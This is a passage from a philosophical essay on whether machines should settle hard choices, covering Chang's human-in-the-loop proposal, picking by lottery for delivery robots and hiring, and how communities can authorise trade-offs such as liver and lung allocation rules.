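Chang's own conclusion about machines is more permissive than Goodman's. In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, Chang (2021) described three ways forward. The ideal is to redesign AI so that it allows for parity and for values that people create by choosing. People could then safely hand over many decisions to it. If that proves impossible, AI should serve as an advanced calculator and make no decisions for us. The most dangerous course, which she thought the world was on, is to keep present designs and hope that the benefits outweigh the risks.

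In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues against banning machines from making decisions. She doubts that any government could enforce a ban, and software already decides what news people read and who qualifies for a mortgage. She proposes that machines make decisions for us but recognise hard choices, where she thinks tossing a coin is wrong. She writes, in a line Wang quotes, that a machine facing such a choice should "halt its processing and await human input".

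Many weapons already keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must launch them or can abort an attack. Under Chang's proposal, when a person steps in depends instead on how the options compare. Recruitment software built to her design could rank Alex above Bill by itself. For Alex and Connie, it would return both names, and a recruiter might then commit to having someone who has built products. The proposal assumes that software can tell which choices are hard, which is disputed.

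Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, describe classifiers in which several neural networks vote on, say, whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. A few early designs similarly returned an error when the vote was tied. Other engineers soon criticised this, and modern systems break the tie themselves. They may pick the animal that was more common in the training data, compare how confident the networks are, use the answer from the network with the lowest index number, or generate a random number.

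None of these methods amounts to willing a reason, which Swanepoel and Corks consider a hallmark of agency. Their contrasting example is a human resources manager who has two equally suitable applicants and decides that one's membership of a debating club will be her reason for choosing that person. They concede that this may look arbitrary to an observer.

The manager's choice would certainly look arbitrary to the other applicant. If debating is relevant to the job, the debater was already slightly better and there was no tie. If it is irrelevant, the manager's reason is not obviously fairer than an index number. The example also involves exactly equal reasons, whereas Chang's case for committing concerns options on a par. Still, it shows a difficulty in applying her theory to hiring. Someone who commits to a career creates a reason and lives with the result, but when a recruiter commits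 to Connie, Alex goes without the job.

A machine can also help a person commit without committing for them. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, imagines somebody torn between becoming a physician and a philosopher. A conversation with a language model might prompt this person to think of a new reason, or its text might contain one that they adopt. Someone who recognises a consideration in the text as a reason, and endorses it, makes it their own, so the model does not become the author of the choice. Villiger accepts, however, that it would be wrong to ask ChatGPT which career is better and simply commit to its answer.

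It seems right that a person can commit to an option for reasons a machine supplied, since people also take reasons from friends and novels. But this may not be what happens at work. A recruiter who has to clear two hundred flagged pairs of candidates before lunch is likely to approve whatever argument the software supplies, without committing to the choice.

### Robots, designers and users

Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that Chang's solution is available to robots. A robot may end up doing one thing rather than another, but they say it has no will to exercise and no personal autonomy that others should respect. A person can create a new reason by making a promise, which gives somebody a claim on them, but a delivery robot creates none by turning left.

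This objection is meant to apply however capable machines become. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that frontier language models already show considerable normative competence, since they can apply general moral commitments to particular situations and govern their behaviour by long constitutional documents. It finds no obvious barrier to their becoming as competent as people. But following a document is different from creating a reason where the document gives no answer, and competence does not confer authority, as the example of the meeting that only its chairperson can run was meant to show.

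*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats normative standing as something people confer on one another by keeping track of each other's commitments, not as a capacity of a system. People assess an AI system's outputs within this practice, but on this account the system does not take part in it, so improving its abilities would not be enough to give it standing. The account raises the possibility that people might one day confer some standing on a machine, as a company does on a new head of hiring, though the paper itself holds that artificial systems cannot have such standing.

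Laitinen and Sahlgren object to the idea that designers can commit on the robot's behalf. They argue that if designers program it to take the quiet street whenever the quiet street and the quick one are on a par, the robot faces no hard choice, because under its settings the quiet street is better. The setting also creates new hard choices. If the quick street becomes a little quicker, it may again be unclear which to take, and the designers' commitment does not cover that case. Laitinen and Sahlgren also question whether designers can exercise a normative power in advance, since nobody can make a meeting's decision before the meeting takes place.

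The last point seems too strict for some cases. A company's board has the authority to adopt a policy of preferring industry experience, and software that chose Connie under that policy would be applying the board's commitment. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare programming a commitment to setting a policy, and their objection is more convincing against an outside engineer who builds such a preference into a product without asking anyone. But the board would still face the new hard choices. Its policy favours Connie over Alex, and presumably over Alex with one more paper. If Alex had ten more papers, it may be unclear whether the board would still want Connie. Human commitments can also lead to new hard choices, as when two promises conflict and neither is weightier. A person can respond by committing again, which a robot can't do because it has only its settings.

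Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that users are not much better placed than designers to settle a robot's hard choices. A phone can carry out its owner's decisions, but a robot that directs itself makes choices that are not its owner's. Owners who adjust the settings in advance face the same problem as designers. They can settle a particular hard choice only by taking control in real time, for example when the robot stops in the street and contacts them. This is Chang's proposal in practice, and it limits how autonomous the robot can be.

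Laitinen and Sahlgren also object that Chang ties normative powers too closely to parity. A meeting can pass a resolution when the right decision is obvious, and you can promise to do something that you otherwise had good reason not to do. Since people also use these powers outside hard choices, it is harder to explain why hard choices in particular need a person. An employer who has authorised software to reject Bill has already let it exercise some of the company's authority, and needs a further reason for not letting it choose between Alex and Connie. The software's lack of normative powers can't be that reason, because it also lacked them when it rejected Bill, but Kozlovski's point about authorship could be.

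### Wang's objections

Wang thinks Chang is wrong to apply her theory of hard choices to existing AI, because the theory defines such choices in terms of reasons and no existing AI responds to reasons. Suppose a car can either arrive slightly sooner, with a 50 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian, or arrive slightly later and keep everyone safe. A human driver chooses safety because of the reasons for it. A well-designed autonomous car also chooses safety every time, but on Wang's view it only follows an ordering of the options, because responding to a reason requires mental states that are about something, and the car has none.

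*Artificial Persons* questions this, suggesting that if people can tell when an AI system isn't acting from a given reason, they should also be able to tell when it is. Chang's proposal holds whether or not machines can respond to reasons, because a machine that can't should leave the commitment to a person. Wang's objection is a bigger problem for Chang's remark that machines "should face hard choices too", since on Wang's view a machine could at most detect that a person would find the choice hard.

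Wang also accuses critics of AI of a double standard, because people have long let ordinary computer programs make decisions without requiring that the programs identify hard choices. Wang grants that AI systems are often more general and less closely supervised than older software, which makes the same defect matter more. The older programs may also have done more harm than people assumed. A mortgage formula from the 1990s, for example, could have settled hard choices badly for years before anyone complained.

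Wang's most practical objection is that pausing can defeat the purpose of automation. An autonomous car might face many hard choices on one journey, and handing each to the driver would make the car pointless and possibly dangerous. Wang expects the same difficulty in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. In recruitment, however, a company can usually wait a day for someone to compare Alex and Connie. Chang's proposal therefore suits hiring much better than combat, where the stakes may be highest and a pause may be impossible.

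### Machines that change their own aims

When a machine has identified a hard choice and nobody has time to answer, it could still pick an option arbitrarily, or it might resolve the choice itself. In Wang's sense, an agent resolves a hard choice by forming a preference where it had none, through deliberation that changes the agent. A program that flips a coin or applies a fixed set of weights selects an option without resolving the choice. People resolve such choices by moderating their desires and reordering their priorities. Wang argues that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives in a comparable way, and calls this the *Resolution Problem*.

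Some systems can already modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but they do so under higher-level procedures that people designed for their own purposes. Wang thinks this is still far from human autonomy. Upbringing and circumstances also influence how people revise their aims, but Wang thinks the difference is one of authority, because people don't usually revise their aims in the service of some higher being. Wang admits that this argument relies on expert opinion about current technology and doesn't prove that a machine with human autonomy is impossible.

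Even if engineers could build an agent that changes its own objectives, there would be good reasons not to. The agent might adopt objectives that conflict with ours. It would only need to adjust its objectives within certain limits to resolve a hard choice, but Wang warns that those limits may be difficult to draw. Its decisions might also be harder to explain, since people would have to keep track of its changing objectives. And people may want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves even if a machine could make them.

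The argument for building such agents is that some choices may come too fast for a person to make and matter too much to be settled at random. Wang adds that picking at random breaks the causal link between an agent's internal state and what it does, and so partly excuses the agent. If people ever want to hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, the agents will have to resolve those choices rather than pick at random. Wang calls this "a big 'if'", since most philosophers seem to doubt that AI agents can be accountable, and declines to give an overall verdict. Accountability is in any case a weak reason for building them, because a person who authorised the machine could answer for it instead.

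Solving the Resolution Problem would not give Chang or Kozlovski what they want either. Suppose Sartre's student had handed his choice to a machine that could revise its own aims. The machine might have deliberated, revised those aims and come to prefer the Free French, but the student would still have had no preference.

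## The view that a machine may simply pick, and the case of delivery robots

If neither Alex nor Connie is the better hire, perhaps there is nothing left to resolve, and a machine that has established this may toss a coin. The rejected candidate cannot object to the toss itself, because hiring them would not have been better. Laitinen and Sahlgren, who doubt that anyone can settle a self-directed robot's hard choices by committing to an option, end by asking whether the solution could be this simple, and say the idea deserves a closer look.

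### Eligible options

Joseph Raz held that reasons often make several options *eligible* without requiring any one of them. An option is eligible when nothing else available is better. Someone with a gift for both law and the clarinet, for example, can reasonably take up either. Laitinen and Sahlgren explain "eligible" as "good enough", which could mislead. A route may be good enough to deliver dinner on time even though another is quicker, less crowded and safer, and then the robot should take the better one.

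The distinction between picking and choosing comes from the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. Sunstein quotes their definition in *Picking vs. Choosing*: people choose when what they take is "determined by the differences in one's preferences". They pick when they have no preference between the options, as when a shopper takes one of two identical cans of soup.

Unlike identical cans, though, the options in a hard choice are not equal. A defender of picking can answer that the shopper may pick because no reason favours either can, and that the same is true of Alex and Connie. That seems right, but while the machine may toss a coin between Alex and Connie, or between Connie and Alex+, it may not toss one between Alex and Alex+.

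In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from selection by a formal lottery such as a coin toss. A shopper who grabs the nearest can of soup picks without a lottery. Software can do something like either. A program that takes the first option in its list will take the same one tomorrow, and so will every copy of it, while a program that draws a random number may not. This difference matters a good deal to a company with thousands of robots.

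### Two routes to one dinner

A delivery robot might have to choose between two routes while carrying someone's dinner. The High Street takes nine minutes, but it is crowded, and a few dozen people will have to step around the robot. The back street is almost empty, but it takes fourteen minutes, and the dinner has a one-in-five chance of arriving late. The company cares about both punctuality and the people on the pavement. If neither route is better, and saving another ten seconds on the High Street would not make it better, the choice is hard and both routes are eligible.

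A route planner that counts only travel time never has to choose between options that have no common measure. Tong and Simoni (2025), in *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots*, simulated robots on the pavements of central Stockholm and compared several ways of planning for unpredictable delays. Every method ranks routes by travel time, and pedestrians count only because they slow the robot down. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, makes the general point that if the aim is to maximise some value, the only possible difficulty is calculation.

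Pedestrians may still benefit by accident, since crowds cause delays and the planner avoids delays. But this depends on how the robot drives. In the simulation, planning for delays improved the worst case by up to 7.4 per cent for robots with a conservative driving style and by only 0.6 per cent for aggressive ones. If only travel time counts, there is apparently less to gain from keeping a robot away from people when it gives them less room, although people would want such a robot kept further away.

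A company that gives weight to pedestrians' interests for their own sake will sometimes face the hard choice. It could have the robot pick, give it a fixed rule, or have it phone the user. Phoning looks like the worst way to choose a street, because the user is hungry and not on the pavement, so is hardly neutral, and the robot takes up space while it waits. Asking once in advance would not help much either, because the options keep changing. Of the 500 pairs of start and end points that Tong and Simoni examined, only five had the same quickest route under all conditions, and the average pair had about 19 different quickest routes.

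The company's staff could answer instead, but there may be too few of them. According to Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, almost every company now relies on robots that navigate by themselves, with human supervisors stepping in only when necessary. It cites a forecast of 559,000 automated delivery vehicles worldwide by 2035, up from 28,000 in 2025. If each of them sent one question a day about which street to take, staff would have to answer more than half a million questions daily.

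A fixed rule is cheaper, and residents can find out what it is and object to it. Legislators can also write one, as in Pennsylvania, which classes delivery robots as pedestrians but requires them to give way to people on foot and on bicycles, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. That law settles who goes first when a robot meets a walker, but not which street the robot should have taken. The company could add its own rule, such as always taking the back street when neither route is better. As Laitinen and Sahlgren pointed out, a rule like that creates new hard choices, and for those the robot would still have to pick at random or call a person.

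Picking also works better than a fixed rule when two machines follow the same rule. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* describes a Miami witness's account of two delivery robots that blocked each other until one backed out. If each robot's rule is to wait for the other, neither will ever move. If each instead tosses a coin every few seconds to decide whether to back up, exactly one will do so in half of the rounds, and the chance that they are still stuck after five rounds is about 3 per cent.

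### Errors on the pavement

Most of the conflicts that made the news in 2025 and 2026 did not involve hard choices. One was an error by the robot maker's own standard. On 13 September 2025 Mark Chaney-Gay, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a Serve Robotics robot cut in front of him and braked, and the two collided. CBS News' *West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision* (2025) reports the company's explanation that a system meant to predict where pedestrians are going and give way to them had instead put the robot in his path.

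On 23 January 2026, an ambulance carrying a patient collided with a Coco delivery robot at a Hollywood junction. Nobody was injured, but a second ambulance had to complete the journey (CBS News, *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported*, 2026). Whoever was at fault, delaying a meal or delaying a patient was not a hard choice.

A third case shows a fixed rule going wrong. On 15 June 2026 a DoorDash robot called Dot drove into a police operation in Arizona despite officers' warnings, and a technician had to remove it. The company said in its defence that Dot "stopped and waited safely" (Geo News, *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona*, 2026). Stopping is a sensible default on an ordinary pavement, but it is wrong inside a police cordon and can be wrong on a kerb. In *Lessons From My Standoff With an Autonomous Sidewalk Robot*, Ackerman (2019)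 describes being stuck in the road in a wheelchair as the traffic light turned green, because a robot was sitting motionless on the only ramp.

A coin toss would not have been acceptable in any of these cases, because one option was clearly better. Defenders of picking can accept this, since their view covers only eligible options. But a company that described such incidents as difficult trade-offs would be excusing a defect.

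News reports are also a poor place to look for hard choices, because a robot that takes one eligible route over another does nothing newsworthy. The closest example is in MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*, where John Roberts of Chicago complains that he and his family had to dodge an oncoming robot while out walking. Nothing had malfunctioned and nobody was hurt. Whether the robot should have been on that pavement at that hour could well be a hard choice between slightly inconveniencing a family and delivering somebody's groceries.

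### Chang's objection and Wang's reply

Chang would object to tossing a coin even between the High Street and the back street, if the two are on a par. Her reasons for allowing a coin toss in other cases would not apply. She allows it when someone lacks information, because they are in effect choosing between two black boxes. She also allows it when options are incomparable, because they lie outside the scope of rational choice, and when a concept is vague, because the chooser may sharpen it arbitrarily.

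Chang objects only that the relation between the two routes cannot make the toss permissible. The toss could still be permissible on what she calls extrinsic grounds, such as saving time. A delivery robot that has to turn left or right before the lights change can toss a coin for that reason. Her objection also depends on the two routes being on a par. If Raz is right that such options are incomparable, or Broome is right that the comparison is vague, Chang's own account permits the toss.

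Chang's alternative to tossing a coin is commitment, so the objection is strongest when a machine tosses a coin even though a person with the right to commit is available. This could happen when a technology firm chooses its first ethicist.

Wang replies that there is nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, though a coin toss would not suit Sartre's student. Both verdicts are hard to dispute, but they raise the question of why the two cases differ.

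High stakes alone do not seem to make it wrong to pick. Hospitals have used lotteries to allocate scarce COVID-19 treatments, where the stakes were very high, and those lotteries were not frivolous. Tossing a coin seems wrong for Sartre's student because the decision will shape who he becomes. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, holds that standard decision theory suits decisions of middling size, and that very small and very big ones need separate treatment. The big decisions she discusses are those that transform the person who makes them, not simply those where there is a lot to lose. A robot's choice of street transforms nobody, which counts in favour of letting it pick.

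The effect on other people is another candidate, since a holiday mainly affects the traveller, while a robot's route affects people who never ordered anything. But an effect on other people doesn't always count against tossing a coin, and it can be the best reason for doing so. The student's mother would probably be appalled to learn that he had tossed a coin over her, yet two patients who need the same dose of a drug might insist on a toss, because otherwise somebody would pick between them on a whim.

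### Giving everyone a chance

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that when many people need something that only a few can have, fairness often requires a lottery. They rely on John Broome's theory, in which people have a *claim* to a good when fairness requires that they get it. Two patients who have waited equally long for a kidney, and are alike in every other relevant way, have equal claims. Giving the kidney to one of them without a lottery overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives each a chance, which Broome regards as the next best thing to the kidney itself.

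Broome also finds it implausible that people whose claims are only slightly weaker should have no chance, so he favours a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims. Jain and colleagues turn this into two conditions, that people with stronger claims must have a greater chance and that everyone with a claim must have some chance. Suppose three patients have claims of strength 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and there are two doses of a drug. If a program draws names one at a time, with chances proportional to the strength of the remaining claims, the third patient gets a dose about 49 per cent of the time, whereas a program that always chose the two patients with the strongest claims would never give the third patient a dose.

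The numbers in this scheme depend on a single scale for claims, which a hard choice lacks, but the two conditions do not need one. If Alex+ has a stronger claim than Alex, and Connie's claim is neither stronger nor weaker than either of theirs, the conditions require only that Alex+ has a better chance than Alex and that everyone has some chance. Chances of 40 per cent for Alex+ and 30 per cent each for Alex and Connie would meet both conditions, as would many other splits. Giving Alex and Connie the same score would normally imply that they are equally good, but giving them the same chance does not.

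But this view differs from the view that a machine may simply pick. Alex is not eligible once Alex+ has applied, yet Broome's theory would still give Alex a chance. An employer might reasonably reply that nobody is owed a chance at a job when a better candidate has applied. That reply is much weaker for kidneys, because even the patient with the weaker claim needs one to live.

Jain and colleagues' second argument applies even if Regan is right that a correct ranking always exists. Software has to estimate people's claims from recorded features, which are often too similar to distinguish one person from another. In a census dataset that researchers use to predict income, 95 per cent of individuals have recorded features that occur in both the high-income and the low-income group. Models with similar overall accuracy can also give different predictions for the same person. A program that always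 acts on its best guess treats that guess as more certain than it is, and its mistakes harm the same people each time.

### When picks add up to a policy

A company that settles each trip by coin toss, and makes ten thousand such trips a month, can predict almost exactly how they will divide. In about 95 per cent of months, between 4,900 and 5,100 of the trips will go down the High Street. Although the company left each trip to chance, it decided to send half of its traffic past those shops, and it could have weighted the coin to send a fifth. People who use the High Street can ask for a reason for the split, even if no one can give a reason for any particular trip. Choosing the split may also be a hard choice.

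The number of robots using a route can also change whether that route is eligible. One robot an hour on the High Street might be no worse than a few late dinners, but one a minute might drive people off the pavement. A program that checks each trip separately could classify both routes as eligible every time and miss the problem. A program that is allowed to pick therefore also needs a limit on how many robots use each route.

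The effect is even larger when all the picks are the same. If the program takes the first route in its list whenever neither route is better, all ten thousand trips go the same way. If every delivery company uses the same map and always prefers the quiet street, their robots will make that street busy.

When employers all make the same picks, they can shut an applicant out of a whole line of work. Jain and colleagues cite a report that over 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of automated hiring tools, HireVue. They draw on work by Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argue that one employer's arbitrary rule does not in itself wrong the applicants it turns away, though it may if it discriminates or breaks a promise. The moral problem arises when many employers apply the same rule, because someone who fails under it has no other employer to turn to. A sensible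 rule can also exclude people like this, but employers cannot justify an arbitrary one by saying that it serves their purposes.

Suppose a hundred applicants are all eligible for jobs at five firms, and each firm makes ten offers. If the firms share one arbitrary rule, the same ten people get all fifty offers. If each firm holds its own lottery, an applicant's chance of getting no offer is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 59 per cent. On average, about 41 people then get at least one offer, although the firms make no more offers than before and have no better information about anyone. The draws have to be independent, since if all five firms bought the same random ordering from one supplier, the same ten people would again get every offer.

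Pavements, unlike most jobs, can be shared by taking turns. A delivery company could therefore also alternate its robots between the High Street and the back street, which would divide the nuisance more evenly than tossing a coin would.

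## The view that the people affected must authorise the trade-off

People who live on the High Street could accept that a delivery company needs some way of dividing its trips, and they might not even mind the result. They could still object that the company decided how to weigh late dinners against a crowded pavement without asking them.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz think complaints like this are central to AI safety. They argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who builds an AI system for public use ranks some people's values above others', which is a political act even if the builders think of it as engineering. Chang wants a machine that faces a hard choice to stop and ask a person. For Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, it also matters who that person is. They think developers should work out where the choices arise and give the people affected a way to take part, rather than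 choose on their behalf.

### Where the values come in

The first of these choices arises before anyone writes code, when somebody has to decide what the system is for, whom it should serve and who gets a say. Giving more people a say makes the result easier to trust but makes it harder to agree on anything engineers can build.

Developers decide during design which facts the system takes into account. A recruitment chatbot that never asks about career breaks can't make allowances for a parent who took one, while one that does ask may score them lower for it. If the developers leave a fact out, nobody can later argue for giving it more weight.

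During training, developers choose what the system should maximise and which tests it must pass. A system can meet its written specification and still behave badly around real people, some of whom will try to manipulate it.

Once the system is in use, it matters what people can do if they dislike it. Dobbe and colleagues distinguish "exit", the ability to stop using a system without risk, from "voice", the ability to raise a concern and get a hearing. Pedestrians can't easily opt out of sharing a pavement with robots, so they especially need voice.

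An earlier version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, from 2019, describes a dispute over Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) loaded publicly available arrest photos into the service and searched for matches with members of Congress. Of the members it wrongly matched, 40 per cent were people of colour, a disproportionate share. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than Amazon recommended for such a risky task. A lower threshold finds more of the people the police are looking for but also flags more innocent people. If customers can choose the threshold, a police department can settle that trade-off without consulting anyone whose face it scans.

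Dobbe and colleagues therefore want developers to make room for dissent. They follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that dissent keeps a majority deliberating when it might otherwise just impose its decision. Developers should let people challenge the design before it is finished, keep channels open for complaints afterwards, and say in advance who is responsible for limiting any harm. If people still can't agree, not building the system should remain an option. That gives objectors some power, but refusing to build a system that would have saved lives also harms people, and the option doesn't settle who should prevail when some of those affected want the system and others don't.

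Some of the choices machines make seem not to need this kind of permission. A program that completes a task, such as driving a car to an address its owner has chosen, seems to need less of it than a program that governs a society. Some systems do both, such as a program that ranks patients for a transplant. It completes a task, but whoever sets its weights also helps decide which patients die.

### Who gets the next liver

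Suppose a donor's liver could go to a very ill patient 400 miles away or to a less ill patient 50 miles away. Sending livers further gives the sickest patients a more equal chance wherever they live, but it costs more, and the longer journey can damage the organ.

Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, simulated how different allocation rules would have worked in the United States, using waiting lists and organ arrivals from 2010 and 2011. They tested hundreds of rules belonging to seven schemes, as Wang describes, and averaged 20 runs of each. One scheme divides the country into districts, and several others draw circles around the donor's hospital. Another ranks all but the most urgent patients nationally by a formula:

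score = severity − λ × distance

Severity here is the patient's MELD score, a standard measure of how ill a liver patient is, and λ is the number of points a patient loses per mile. If the distant patient has a severity of 35 and the nearby one 28, a λ of 0.01 gives them scores of 31 and 27.5, so the distant patient gets the liver. A λ of 0.03 gives them 23 and 26.5, so the nearby patient gets it. The choice is never hard for the program, because whoever set λ has already decided how much distance counts against severity.

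For each rule, the researchers recorded the number of deaths and the distance the organs travelled. They also measured regional fairness by how much areas differed in how sick patients typically were at transplant. A rule favours some places over others if patients in one area have to become much sicker than those elsewhere before they get a liver.

A rule drops out if another does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Anyone who accepts the measures should agree to drop it. The remaining rules form a curve along which improving one measure worsens another. The researchers left the choice among these rules to transplant policymakers.

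One large gain didn't depend on that choice. The team had also used machine learning to predict which patients would die or have to leave the waiting list within three months. When the simulation ranked patients by this prediction, called OPOM, instead of by MELD, it produced on average 418 fewer deaths a year, even with the existing 11 districts. So poor prediction caused some deaths that might have been put down to a value judgment. Kasiske, Pyke and Snyder (2020), in *Continuous distribution as an organ allocation framework*, report that the distance formula combined with OPOM produced the lowest overall mortality. But they wonder whether the transplant community will accept a "black box", so its members may still have to weigh saving lives against being able to explain a decision.

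Agreeing on the measures is also difficult. McMichael (2024) counts all the deaths that a timely transplant might have prevented, and finds evidence that the areas with the greatest need routinely have to send organs to wealthier and more urban ones. McMichael would limit new policies so that these deaths are spread evenly across the country. Kasiske and colleagues argue that organs should go to individuals, not regions, and that it is a fallacy to assume that everyone in a poor area is poor. They cite an analysis in which replacing districts with circles had little effect on patients grouped by education, insurance or the risk score of their community. But the transplant network did not collect individual patients' household incomes, so the analysis could not show directly how the change would affect poorer patients. Policy makers can't give weight to incomes that nobody recorded, so Dobbe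 and colleagues' point about design applies here.

People who authorise a rule because of a simulation are also relying on a forecast. Kasiske and colleagues write that the liver simulator reliably predicts the direction of a change but not its size, which seems to overstate its reliability, given their own figures. In 2013 the network began sharing livers for very sick patients across wider areas. The simulator had predicted that deaths in the most urgent category would rise from 458 to 502 per 100 years of waiting time, but they fell from 542 to 396.

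### How a group can settle a hard choice

The same approach has since helped produce a national rule for allocating lungs. In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues describe a score that adds up points for expected survival after a transplant, medical urgency, distance, being hard to match, and being a child or a former living donor. These components measure very different things in different units, and each has its own weight. People broadly agree on what to include but argue about the weights.

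The researchers left the choice of weights to a committee of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which oversees all American transplants, and showed it how various outcomes would change with the weights. The committee's proposal went out for public comment in August 2021, the network's board approved it in December, and it took effect on 9 March 2023. The team's simulations suggest that the new rule prevents 62 deaths a year on the waiting list, and simulations by the national transplant registry suggest 87.

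Suppose two sets of weights had been on a par, so that nothing about their effects made either the right one. On Chang's theory, an individual could then create a reason for one option by committing to it. The 2019 version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* suggests that communities can do something similar. When the people affected by a system clash, they have to specify new criteria for it, which the paper likens to Chang's will-based reasons.

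A group may be able to authorise a trade-off without relying on Chang's disputed theory. Boards and parliaments can create duties by passing resolutions, so people can have a duty to follow the new lung weights whether or not the vote created a reason to prefer them. An engineer who programs the weights the board voted for is carrying out its decision, but would have no such authority if they picked the weights alone.

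Still, a group's decision differs from a personal commitment. If Sartre's student commits to staying with his mother, he has put his own will behind the choice. But a patient who wanted urgency to count for more is subject to weights that other people chose. If the decision binds that patient, it must be because the procedure was fair, since the patient never committed to those weights.

A group may also have no settled preference to express. Imagine three committee members who have to choose between a rule with the fewest deaths, a rule that treats regions most evenly and a rule with the shortest journeys:

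| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Fewest deaths | Even regions | Short journeys |
| Member 2 | Even regions | Short journeys | Fewest deaths |
| Member 3 | Short journeys | Fewest deaths | Even regions |

By two votes to one, the committee prefers fewest deaths to even regions, even regions to short journeys, and short journeys to fewest deaths. Whatever it adopts, a majority would have preferred another rule. If it votes on two rules at a time and drops the loser, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. A fair procedure therefore has to cover who sets that order as well as who votes.

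### When there is a right answer

Sahlgren and Laitinen warn that some trade-offs may have a right answer that no vote can change. In such a case the group is answering a question rather than creating a reason, and it can get the answer wrong. Restricting the vote to the curve of remaining rules doesn't prevent this. A rule that causes 500 extra deaths a year but shortens the average liver's journey by one mile stays on the curve if no other rule has journeys as short. A board that voted for it would still be making a terrible mistake.

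Some writers on liver policy think regional fairness also has a right answer. *Fair is fair* (Parent and Caplan, 2017) calls the regional differences in preventable liver deaths under the old districts drastic and inequitable. If that is right, a majority in the better-supplied regions could not have made those differences fair by voting to keep them.

One response is to limit what people may vote for. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* suggests that requirements of justice, such as treating patients equally whatever their sex or ethnicity, could limit policies that otherwise aim at the greatest benefit. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* says that European human rights law similarly lets states decide how to balance utility and equality, but requires them to use a transparent process and not to discriminate. In the United States, a federal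 regulation forbids policy makers to allocate organs by where a patient lives, except where the regulation's other requirements make that necessary.

A narrower form of the view survives Sahlgren and Laitinen's warning. A vote can settle a choice between eligible options. It can also give a body the right to act when nobody can tell which option is better, just as a parliament can legitimately pass a tax law that turns out to be unwise. But a vote can't make a bad option good. People who disagree about a trade-off often disagree about whether it even has a right answer, so someone also needs the authority to decide where the guardrails go.

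### Cases nobody voted on

An authorised rule can have effects that the people who authorised it did not intend, because others change their behaviour in response. In 2018 the OPTN changed its rules for allocating hearts to help patients at high risk of dying on the waiting list, including those on short-term mechanical support. Hospitals have used such support more since then, though its use differs between centres, and *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* says the change may have made access less equal. Supporters of the new rule had agreed to favour the most urgent patients, and that agreement does not extend to favouring patients whose hospitals use more mechanical support.

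The people affected could authorise a standing body, as well as a rule, to decide cases the rule does not foresee. The National Liver Review Board, for example, can give extra points to transplant candidates with liver cancer. This works when there is time to review a case, but a weapon in combat may have to act in an unforeseen case before any board could review it.

Revising the rule itself can take years. Papalexopoulos and colleagues note that the American kidney rules took a decade to develop, during which the network simulated well over 30 options. Changes to the liver rules have also been slow. The network's board voted in December 2018 to replace the old districts with circles, according to *Liver policy*, a page from HRSA, the responsible US health agency. That month the board also endorsed a move towards points formulas without geographic boundaries. *Continuous Distribution of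 Livers and Intestines Update, Summer 2024* (McDermott and Balfour, 2024) records that the liver committee was still consulting the public about such a formula that summer. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, have since simulated thousands of kidney policies and given committee members an interactive website to explore them. Members should get results sooner, but they still have to agree.

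### People without a vote

Civilians in an enemy town can't vote on how an attacking army weighs their lives against destroying a bridge. The attacking country's parliament can authorise the rules, but it represents the people who gain from the attack rather than the people who may die in it. The civilians' government might speak for them in negotiations on autonomous weapons, but that helps little if it doesn't care about them.

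Rejected job applicants have no vote either, but this seems much less troubling. Alex has a lot at stake in how the technology company weighs publications against experience, yet has no right to help write the job description. Applicants can reasonably demand that the company obey laws against discrimination, and they may be able to vote for the legislature that makes those laws. So being affected by a choice doesn't by itself give someone the right to authorise it. Anyone who thinks the people affected must authorise the trade-off has to explain why enemy civilians have a stronger claim to a say than applicants do. The obvious explanation is that the civilians may be killed, and they have a right to life, whereas nobody has a right to a particular job.

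The liver case also leaves out some patients. Bertsimas and colleagues counted deaths on the waiting list, after removal from it and after a transplant, but not the deaths of people who needed a liver and never got onto the list. McMichael's measure seems broad enough to include these people, but counting them doesn't give them a say in the trade-off.

### Token consultation

People who are included in a decision may still have no influence over it. Dobbe and colleagues themselves mention concerns that organisations increasingly co-opt participatory design and make it meaningless. *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation*, from 2012, notes that some allocation bodies may involve patients but that it is unclear how much those patients contribute. Their contribution could make a difference, because the kidney patients in the study rarely argued for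 maximising the total health benefit from the organs.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a consultation is genuine. OPTN (2021) reports that its ethics committee made no substantive changes to a paper on the new points systems after public comment, because the paper had widespread support. That could mean the committee had written a good draft, or that few critics replied. A case where comments changed a weight or stopped a proposal would be better evidence that the public had real power. A handful of American cities have gone further with face recognition and banned municipal agencies from using it.

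## Whether software can recognise a hard choice

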